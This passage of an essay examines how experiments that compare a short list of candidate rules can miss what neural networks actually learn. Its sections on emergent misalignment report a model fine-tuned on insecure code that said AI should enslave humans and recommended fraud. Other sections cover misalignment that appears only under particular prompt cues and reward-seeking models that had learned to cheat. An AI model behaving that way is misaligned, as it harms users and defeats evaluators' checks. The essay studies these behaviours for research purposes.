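Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences were fragile. It is also what one would expect of a model that fits its training data. When every example is ambiguous, both approaches fit perfectly, so the documents a model read earlier can determine which one it learns. After the replacement, only one approach fits every example. The models could have kept their original preference and memorised the exceptions, but they mostly didn't. The result shows that the documents' influence was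 weak compared with direct evidence, which matters because real training data often contain some mistakes.

Varying the price measures strength more directly. After fully ambiguous fine-tuning, the model that had read about the Charter followed it at a similar rate even as the Charter's choice became more expensive. After the 2% replacement, that rate fell sharply as the price rose.

The effect of reading about the Charter also depended on the training method. In a model that answered without reasoning first, it made a 34% difference to the model's choices after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only an 8% difference after reinforcement learning on the same task. When a model did reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

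The models' stated preferences were a poor guide to these changes. The versions with and without the 2% replacement endorsed the Charter at roughly equal rates in conversation, although one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Most experiments used one seed per setting, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

By these standards, all the experiments provide only limited evidence of a stable disposition. The evidence is perhaps strongest for reward-seeking, because it appeared across several tasks and features, grew during training, and was stronger in models that had learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues still describe it as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, since a model may attend to graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

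### Whether to call these patterns goals

The main reason to call these patterns goals is that they predict behaviour in new situations. The coin agent could cross levels it had never seen, so it had not memorised a sequence of moves. The rule "it goes right" predicts what it will do in thousands of levels, including those with a permeable wall. In the maze experiment, 24 scores summarise an agent's choices between the two objects in each of 276 pairs.

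Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent was goal-directed by comparing two explanations of its path through a small grid. One explanation treats the agent as trying to reach some square, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed instructions. Each explanation gives the path a probability. The negative logarithm of that probability is a score, much like a description length, and a lower score means a better fit. One agent went to the place where its target had been in training. Its path scored 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the test classified it as goal-directed. Another agent got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point, and the test classified it as a device because the scores were 72 and 69.

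The test depends on a list of possible goals and the prior probability of each. In the grid, the list contained every square the agent could reach, including the target's old position. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

There is also reason to doubt that a single goal produces the behaviour. The coin agent's actor and critic fitted different goals. The maze agents may have been attracted to colours and shapes separately, without representing "a red cross" as a goal. If the models in the ship experiment had learned the general aim of following the Charter, they should have followed all seven of its clauses. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that used only five. The models learned those five fully, but the large model followed the other two only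 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the Charter.

Whether an agent counts as misgeneralising also depends on the definition. Friedl and colleagues count an agent only if it pursues the wrong goal as well as possible. An agent that runs past the coin and sometimes gets stuck would not strictly qualify, though it is a standard example of the problem. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like a fixed routine. This definition suits real agents better but takes more judgement to apply.

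It seems reasonable to use "goal" for a pattern that predicts what a system will do across a stated range of situations, as long as the word doesn't imply that the pattern will continue outside that range. For example, Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking gives the same result whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The first kind of model might keep trying to please graders that no longer have power over it, while the second would have no reason to.

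## How a candidate list can miss the behaviour that matters

Tests of grammar rules, goals and values all compare a list of candidates, so they can miss a rule, goal or value that isn't on the list. Philosophers of science have long debated the same problem in science, where researchers can only choose between theories that someone has proposed.

### The best of a bad lot

People often compare the available explanations of some evidence and conclude that the best one is true, which is called *inference to the best explanation*. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that all the available explanations may be false, so the chosen one may be only the best of a bad lot.

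Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates this with a version of an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but very unlikely to be true, because the list leaves out a mouse.

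Ladyman, Douven, Horsten and van Fraassen (1997) explain in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that inference to the best explanation needs an extra premise, that no explanation we have failed to think of is as good as the best one we have. An experimenter who finds that a network's answers fit C₁ better than C₂ needs a similar premise to conclude that the network learned C₁.

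Peter Lipton, a leading defender of this kind of inference, gave two replies. One was to compare a hypothesis with its denial, since the two cover every possibility. Dellsén answers that a bare denial usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was a break-in" explains the scene but "there was no break-in" doesn't, so comparing them is uninformative. Similarly, "the network did not learn C₁" doesn't predict any particular answers.

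Lipton also argued that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were roughly true. Since those background theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, he concluded that scientists must be fairly good at proposing true theories. Dellsén replies that "reliably" can mean either following the evidence or ranking the true theory highest. Early in the twentieth century, geologists ranked fixed continents above continental drift. The evidence they had arguably supported that ranking, so they were reliable in the first sense, even though the theory they ranked highest was false.

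Jonah Schupbach later replied that any form of inference gives bad results from bad inputs, so the fault lies with the list. I think the mouse example is a good answer to this. Its premises are true, since the prank is the best of the three explanations, but its conclusion is still improbable.

In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey accepts that the usual version of inference to the best explanation fails. For example, someone who is angry with one flatmate may find a mess in the kitchen and blame that flatmate without ever thinking of the other one. Davey's remedy is to require the winner to be the best of all the *easily available* explanations, including those the person would think of when calmer or after asking an expert. A harder case is a search for Bigfoot in an unfamiliar forest. The searcher finds nothing, and the best explanation seems to be that Bigfoot isn't there, but the forest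 keeps surprising them. Davey argues that the searcher isn't yet justified in believing even that this explanation is the best available, because further evidence could easily change the ranking.

This defends the inference by making its premise harder to satisfy, so it doesn't help an experimenter who wrote the list hastily. The rule of picking the rarest symbol, which Wilson and Frank added to the hierarchical task, was probably easily available in Davey's sense. The case of the networks that learned neither of two groups is more like the forest case, because the researchers suspected there were simple solutions missing from their list but could not say what they were.

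### Theories that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to take the problem seriously in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If even the best scientists keep missing such *unconceived alternatives*, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

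Anjan Chakravartty called this argument a "red herring". Magnus (2009) disagrees, arguing that unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short when it does, which a list of discarded theories would not.

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies that the risk varies. It depends on how much time has passed since a theory first appeared and on how the scientific community is organised, so a poor record in one period doesn't transfer automatically to another. A small calculation shows why a long search can be reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good unlisted rule exists, and that each independent attempt to find it would succeed 30% of the time. After five failed attempts, the chance that the rule exists is

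(0.5 × 0.7⁵) / (0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 14%.

This reply depends heavily on the failures being independent. Five colleagues who learned the same linguistics may all overlook the same rule, and their five failures may then provide little more evidence than one. Many candidate lists in machine learning are also recent and the work of one team, so the reply is weaker for them than for a theory that rival laboratories have challenged for a century.

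### Putting a number on "something else"

Bayesian reasoning gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the *likelihood* (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If there are two candidate rules with the same prior but likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.005, their final probabilities are 80% and 20%.

The calculation assumes that one of the two rules is correct. To drop the assumption, one can add a *catch-all* hypothesis, which *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false. Give "something else" a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.3, and share the remaining 0.8 equally between the candidates:

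| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 11% |
| C₂ | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 3% |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 86% |

C₁ is still four times as probable as C₂, but it has gone from a clear favourite to a long shot.

The figure of 0.3 does most of the work, and it is hard to justify. The likelihood of the catch-all is an average over all the unlisted rules:

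P(E | something else) = Σ P(r | something else) × P(E | r),

where E is the evidence and r runs through the unlisted rules. Nobody can fill in the terms for rules that nobody has thought of. If the likelihood is 0.001 instead of 0.3, C₁ gets 78%. If it is 1, C₁ gets about 4%.

The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in a discussion with Leonard Savage, which was published in 1962 and is partly reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover all the possibilities, and Barnard thought we can never list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

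The likelihoods also depend on how the evidence is described. If E is one exact series of 20 yes/no answers, a likelihood of 0.02 is very high, because guessing would produce that series only about once in a million attempts. A likelihood of 0.3 for "something else" would then be hard to believe, because it would mean that the unlisted rules together predicted that exact series with probability 0.3. If E is only "most answers match neither candidate", 0.3 is much more reasonable.

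A theory with a tiny prior can still matter if it predicts the evidence well, so it can be a mistake to estimate the catch-all's likelihood from the most probable known rivals and ignore the rest. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) examine this shortcut in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. In the example above, if "something else" has a prior of only 0.01 but a likelihood of 0.9, its posterior probability is 42%, close behind C₁ at 46%.

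Wesley Salmon proposed comparing theories only with each other. The ratio of C₁ to C₂ is 4 to 1 whatever the catch-all's probability, so an experimenter can safely report that ratio. Other Bayesians keep the catch-all, and when someone proposes a new rule, they take its prior out of the catch-all's share and leave the ratios between the old rules unchanged. Both approaches are sensible, but neither gives the probability that the network learned C₁.

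### Testing only one's own idea

People can miss a simple rule even when they can test anything they like. For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted, and announced the rule when they felt sure.

The rule was "numbers in increasing order". A student who suspected "each number goes up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Every set that goes up by two fits the rule, so the student could keep succeeding without discovering the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal it. Only 6 of the 29 students got the rule right with their first announcement, and 22 began with a wrong one.

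Wason thought the students failed to look for evidence against their ideas, and many psychologists took the result to show irrational bias. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha disputed this in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They described the students as using a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases that should fit if their hypothesis is correct. A positive test refutes the hypothesis whenever the answer is no, so using this strategy is different from avoiding refutation.

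Whether positive testing works depends on how the hypothesis and the true rule overlap. Suppose each covers 100 of 1,000 possible cases, with 60 in common. A randomly chosen case from inside the hypothesis refutes it 40% of the time (40 of 100), while one from outside refutes it about 4% of the time (40 of 900). Positive tests are therefore the better choice when both the hypothesis and the rule cover a small minority of cases, as many useful hypotheses do. Wason's task was unusual because the true rule was very broad and the obvious hypothesis lay entirely inside it, so positive tests could never refute that hypothesis.

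I think Klayman and Ha are right that the strategy is reasonable in general. But the students could not tell that theirs was an exceptional case, and neither can an experimenter whose candidate rule is narrower than the rule a network has learned. If a network has learned to write harmful answers to everything, tests for harmful code will keep coming back positive.

### Shape, texture or neither

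A long-running example of a two-item list comes from image recognition, where the candidates are an object's shape and its surface texture. In ordinary photographs, the two usually indicate the same label, so a network could learn to use either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated them by blending images, for example by combining the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

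Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one category with the texture of another, and showed them to people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless as a clue, its figure rose to 81%, so the preference for texture wasn't a fixed property of the network's design.

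The percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that when CNNs could use all their labels, their answers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time on average, so about three quarters matched neither. Restricting the networks to a small set of labels raised the shape matches to 20% and the texture matches to 30%. The shape's share of the matching answers rose from about 16% to 40% only because the networks had fewer answers to choose from.

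A ratio also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that the ratio is the same whether a network identifies the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time, or the shape 80% of the time and the texture 20% of the time.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the forced choice between shape and texture, which leaves out colour. The blended textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and they took up more of the picture because they filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

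Instead of making cues conflict, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter and turned pictures grey to remove colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

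| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that the texture bias was largely a product of the test. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

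The comparison is uneven because, by Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied on texture could have kept using what remained. Shuffling also breaks up any texture whose pattern is larger than a piece, and it adds artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them and may introduce distortions.

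The two experiments also measure different things. A network can follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet lose more accuracy without local shape than without texture. The original test still supports reasonably well the claim that CNNs prefer texture to shape in these blended images, but not the broader claim that they recognise objects by texture, because it never included local shape as a separate option.

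### Equal scores, different behaviour

Ordinary training sets can be ambiguous without anyone intending it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

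They repeated the training with small changes that should not matter, such as a different seed, and then gave the resulting models *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. Models that scored nearly the same on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests in all of these areas.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a network that ignored it would do worse on the ordinary test, and retraining with another seed should produce the same fault. In an underspecified problem, some of the models with top scores may be perfectly good, but the ordinary test can't be used to identify them.

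They used three kinds of stress test. One compares accuracy across groups within the test data. Suppose 95% of eye scans come from camera A and 5% from camera B. A model that is right 90% of the time with both cameras scores 90% overall. So does a model that is right 92% of the time with A and 52% of the time with B, because 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52 = 90. You have to measure accuracy separately for each camera to see that the second model is of little use to a clinic with camera B.

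Another kind of test changes the source of the data, for instance by blurring the pictures or using a different instrument. The third changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

These tests are broader than a comparison of two candidate rules because they don't require anyone to name the rule a model follows. But someone still has to choose the groups, the new sources and the details. Twenty yes/no facts about a patient define more than a million groups, and nobody will check them all. Models that agree on every stress test may still differ on one that nobody ran. They may also all share a fault, which comparing seeds can't reveal.

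### Insecure code and the questions nobody asked

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI and elsewhere reported a result that a test limited to coding would have missed, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

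The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, recommended fraud as a way to make money and offered dangerous ideas to people who were bored. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

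Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how researchers discovered a model's harmful answers by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. The model rated the security of its code 15 out of 100, which was fair, and then rated its own alignment with human values only 40. When the researchers followed up by asking for a napalm recipe, the model refused. It gave harmful answers only when they asked harmless, open questions, such as what it wished for.

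At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples, "put security flaws in code" and "give harmful answers to any request". Both predict insecure code for every coding request, so a coding test can't separate them, however many programs it includes. Such a test would have shown that the model had learned its training task well. If the model had also written insecure code in other programming languages, the experimenter might have reported that it had generalised to them. Neither rule was quite right, because the model answered most, but not all, other questions normally.

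The effect also depended on how users asked for the code. It disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure answers but had users ask for them for educational purposes. Training on secure code didn't produce it either.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. They were rating results the team had already written out, so their ratings don't show what they would have predicted unprompted. But people who find a result highly surprising are unlikely to have included it in their own candidate list.

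Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is quite predictable. They ran the training examples and 822 test prompts through models before the harmful training, and measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average representation of the training examples. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Switching the format of the training examples between advice and code reduced the effect by about half on average.

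This is useful evidence that the harmful answers follow a pattern. But the method predicts which prompts will produce the most harmful answers, and the researchers had already decided to score harmfulness and chosen prompts that allowed a harmful answer. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment could have calculated the same distances without knowing to look for harmful answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure it almost immediately, but this depended largely on how long the example answers were. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. It is therefore hard to say how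 often a given kind of training will cause the problem, but one model with serious misbehaviour outside the coding test is enough to show that a candidate list can miss the behaviour that matters.

### Wrong labels, false nulls and untested harm

An incomplete list can cause several kinds of error, and they have different consequences.

A *wrong label* is an incorrect description of a real pattern. "Hierarchical" was probably the wrong label for transformers that picked the rarest symbol. It may also be wrong to say that the model in the insecure-code experiment learned malice from malicious examples, though that was a natural description. *Position* (2026) reports that models trained to express aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%), and models trained on crude toilet-related preferences did so in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier group had found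 4.0% after training on insecure code. The comparison is rough, and another AI model judged the answers, but it suggests that malicious examples aren't necessary. A wrong label leads to wrong predictions about new cases, but other researchers can examine and correct the published result.

A *false null* is a test result that shows no effect when there is one. The napalm question could have produced a false null if the researchers had asked nothing else, because a model's refusal of an openly harmful request is little evidence of how it answers harmless ones. Chance can also produce a false null. If 5.9% of answers are harmful, a sample of ten independent answers has about a 54% chance of containing no harmful ones. With 50 answers, the chance falls to about 5%.

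Collecting more answers won't reveal a behaviour that depends on a cue the test never includes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data, and finds that they can leave misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains particular cues. A test without those cues would pass a model that is still misaligned.

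Averaging across behaviours can also produce a false null result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. If a test covers ten behaviours equally and one rises from 0% to 30% while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 3 points.

The remaining error is to miss a *harmful behaviour that nobody tested*, which can happen even if the experimenter has made no mistake about anything on the list. A coding test would have correctly found that Betley's model wrote insecure code, but it would have produced no result, right or wrong, about the model's conversation. This error is especially hard to notice because repeating the test doesn't reveal it. A wrong label can fail its next prediction, and a false null can fail a replication, but the coding test would keep giving the same correct answer about code.

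### The case for short lists

Despite these problems, a limited list of exact rules is still useful because experiments can refute the claim that a network follows one of them. For example, the claim that the network outputs the middle symbol is wrong if it gives b for a string with a in the middle. No experiment can refute the claim that the network "learned something else", because any answers would be compatible with it. Wilson and Frank could show that transformers weren't following the hierarchical rule because Kharitonov and Chaabouni had stated exactly what that rule was.

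A long list also makes it easier to match some rule by luck. On a test of ten yes/no questions, a network that answers at random has a 0.3% chance of matching one of three rules that each predict a different set of answers. With 200 such rules the chance is about 20%, and with 1,024, one for every possible set of answers, the network is certain to match one. An experimenter who adds rules therefore needs more test questions to learn anything from a match.

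Naming even one rival rule can help people think of the right tests. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues repeated Wason's task but told people there were two rules, DAX and MED, and that every set of three numbers belonged to one or the other. DAX was Wason's original rule and MED covered everything else. About 60% of people got the rule right at the first attempt, far more than in the usual version. A set that didn't fit their idea of DAX was a positive test of MED, so they had a reason to try it.

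Short lists therefore work well for testing a specific claim about a learner, and many of the corrections described above began with a precise but mistaken claim. They are much less useful for detecting behaviour that nobody has made a claim about. Before Betley's team asked their open questions, nobody had published a prediction of how a model trained on insecure code would answer them.

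## Ways to find generalisations nobody listed

To find a rule that nobody has proposed, researchers need some other source of candidates than the experimenter's imagination.

### Every function on seven bits

If the inputs are short enough, every possible rule can have its own index number, so no list is necessary. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied small networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. There are 2^7 = 128 different inputs, so a network's answers form a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) such strings. Each string describes a function completely. The quus problem disappears because there are no further inputs on which the network could do something else.

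Nobody can examine 10^38 functions one at a time, so Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled them by giving a network random weights and recording its 128 answers, repeating this up to ten billion times. The share of samples that produced a given function is an estimate of its probability.

The probabilities turned out to be extremely uneven. If r is a function's rank, with 1 for the most common, this formula fitted the results without any adjustment:

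P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7r).

By this formula, random weights produce the most common function about 1.1% of the time. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. The common functions were also simple, in that their strings of answers were easy to compress.

To test whether their results for random weights carry over to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network with two standard types of method. They compared how often training found each function with an estimate of how often random weights would produce it, counting only weights that fit the training set. The frequencies and estimates agreed closely, with some scatter, though the researchers say the question needs much more work. If the agreement holds, two rules that fit an ambiguous training set should appear across training seeds in roughly the same ratio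 as they do among random networks. For a toy network, this supplies the relative probabilities that the counting arguments about scheming lack.

These experiments could not show that the preference for simple functions made networks generalise, because the researchers had no good way to change that preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it by using ten-layer networks in which a wider spread of starting weights makes the preference weaker. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit, and tested it on the other 64. They used 1,000 random starts for each target function.

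Networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both types of network did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Even the weaker preference was enormous by ordinary standards, since it made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. It still failed because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−aK), then the total probability at complexity K is proportional to

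2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K).

When a is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. That is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for the networks that generalised well. If a were 0.8, functions 50 bits more complex would have about 1,000 (2^10) times the total probability. So the number of complex functions matters, but a strong enough bias can offset it.

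The preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that a simple formula predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. The formula multiplies the total probability at each complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity again generalised worse on handwritten digits and photographs, but those systems were too large for the full calculation.

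Sampling still misses many functions. If the formula for P(r) holds over the whole range, the ten billion most common functions together have only about a quarter of the total probability. Most of the rest would appear once or never in a sample of that size. Sampling can show how complex the learned functions tend to be, but it can't give a reliable frequency for most of them.

A string of 128 answers shows exactly what a network does, but it doesn't explain that behaviour or show whether it has a short description. The method also soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With nine bits instead of seven, there are already about 10^154 functions.

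### Every good decision tree

For some simpler learners, a computer can find every well-fitting model without sampling. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes/no tests to an input until it reaches a "leaf", which gives the answer. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that finds all the trees nearly as good as the best one, a collection called a *Rashomon set*.

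The program scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf:

score = share of examples wrong + λ × number of leaves.

A lower score is better, and the set contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. Suppose λ is 0.01, ε is 0.1, and the best tree has five leaves and gets 10% of the examples wrong. Its score is 0.10 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15, so the limit is 0.165. A tree with six leaves and 10.5% errors scores exactly 0.165 and belongs to the set. If it got 11% wrong, it would score 0.17 and be excluded.

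With only ten yes/no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. TreeFARMS avoids building most of them. It takes a partly built tree and assumes that the unfinished branches will make the fewest possible mistakes. If the score is still over the limit, every finished version of that tree would be too, so the program discards them all at once.

On Monk2, a small standard dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees found 488 different ones. Other methods, which trained trees repeatedly on different parts of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods weren't good enough to belong to the set. Training a model with many seeds may therefore not cover the possibilities.

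The full set also shows how ambiguous the data are. Xin and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered to every tree in the set. In data on who would accept a bar coupon, how often people already went to bars was important in every good tree. If a feature matters a lot in some good trees and hardly at all in others, the data don't settle whether a model should use it.

A Rashomon set lists possible models but doesn't give their probabilities or show which tree a particular training method would produce, so it can't measure that method's inductive bias by itself. The set can also miss good models of other types. TreeFARMS covers small trees with yes/no features, and nobody has a comparable list for a large neural network.

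### Training models to disagree

A neural network can help to write the candidate list if its training rewards it for finding more than one rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A network could learn to recognise the animal or the background. Their method, DivDis, tries to find both rules as follows:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer.
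2. Train every head to give the correct labels for the training pictures.
3. At the same time, show the heads unlabelled pictures from the setting where the network will be used, and penalise them if one head's answers help to predict another's.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The penalty uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's output reveals about another's. If two heads each output "cow" half the time and always agree, their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It is the same if they always disagree, because each output still determines the other. If the outputs are independent, the heads agree half the time and the mutual information is zero. Lee and colleagues chose this penalty because a head that reversed another head's outputs would be using the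 same feature.

One test of DivDis used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Each model was scored by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads, while two networks trained separately in the usual way scored 34.8%. Adding the fourth step to the separate networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because the two networks differed little. Training with extra seeds won't reveal the alternative rule if every run has the same strong bias.

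The unlabelled pictures matter as much as the training set. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, which pushes its models to disagree on every unlabelled input. DivDis worked best when the true rule and the misleading rule agreed on half of those inputs, and D-BAT worked best when they agreed on none. This is expected, because each method's penalty rewards that amount of disagreement. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

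Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made one design succeed while another did no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. Looking for more than two rules produced no meaningful improvement. If the first stage misses the right rule, a person can't recover it, because they only choose among the heads.

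So the experimenter no longer has to name the rules but must still supply inputs on which they differ. For example, unlabelled coding requests would not have exposed the wider misbehaviour of the model trained on insecure code.

DivDis seems more useful as a source of candidate rules. It doesn't measure a network's ordinary bias, because the penalty pushes the heads toward rules they might never learn otherwise. An experimenter could describe what each head does, then train networks normally and count how many follow each rule.

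Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, use disagreement between models to improve accuracy. They studied models that adjust to new, unlabelled pictures by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs of an existing method with different random seeds ended with almost the same average uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Shamsi and colleagues therefore keep several deliberately different versions of the model and combine their predictions, which improved accuracy by a few percentage points. Combining predictions is sensible for that purpose, but an experimenter who wants to know what the versions learned should look at their answers separately.

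### Asking what the examples meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a system should notice when its examples fit several concepts and ask its user which one they meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with an old fable about a network that seemed to detect tanks hidden in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine. A person who saw the photographs might have thought of both possibilities and asked which was intended.

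A system that asks only about cases near the edge of the rule it has already learned can end up with a more exact version of the wrong rule. If it has learned to identify tanks by brightness, it might show the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness and ask whether they are tanks. The user would say no, and the system would conclude that only very bright pictures show tanks.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that label the examples a model is least certain about. When a misleading feature predicts the labels in training, a model can be confidently wrong about the cases that would correct it. Suppose a model that relies on brightness gives "tank" a probability of 0.98 for a sunny photograph of an empty forest. Its uncertainty is low, so the method won't choose this photograph. If a second model relies on the shape of a tank and gives a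 probability of 0.03, the disagreement makes the photograph an obvious choice for labelling.

Arbital suggests blocking the rule a system has already learned and seeing whether it can learn a different one from the same examples. DivDis does something similar. Arbital also suggests looking for features that the positive examples share but the learned rule leaves out. In the fable, these would include tanks.

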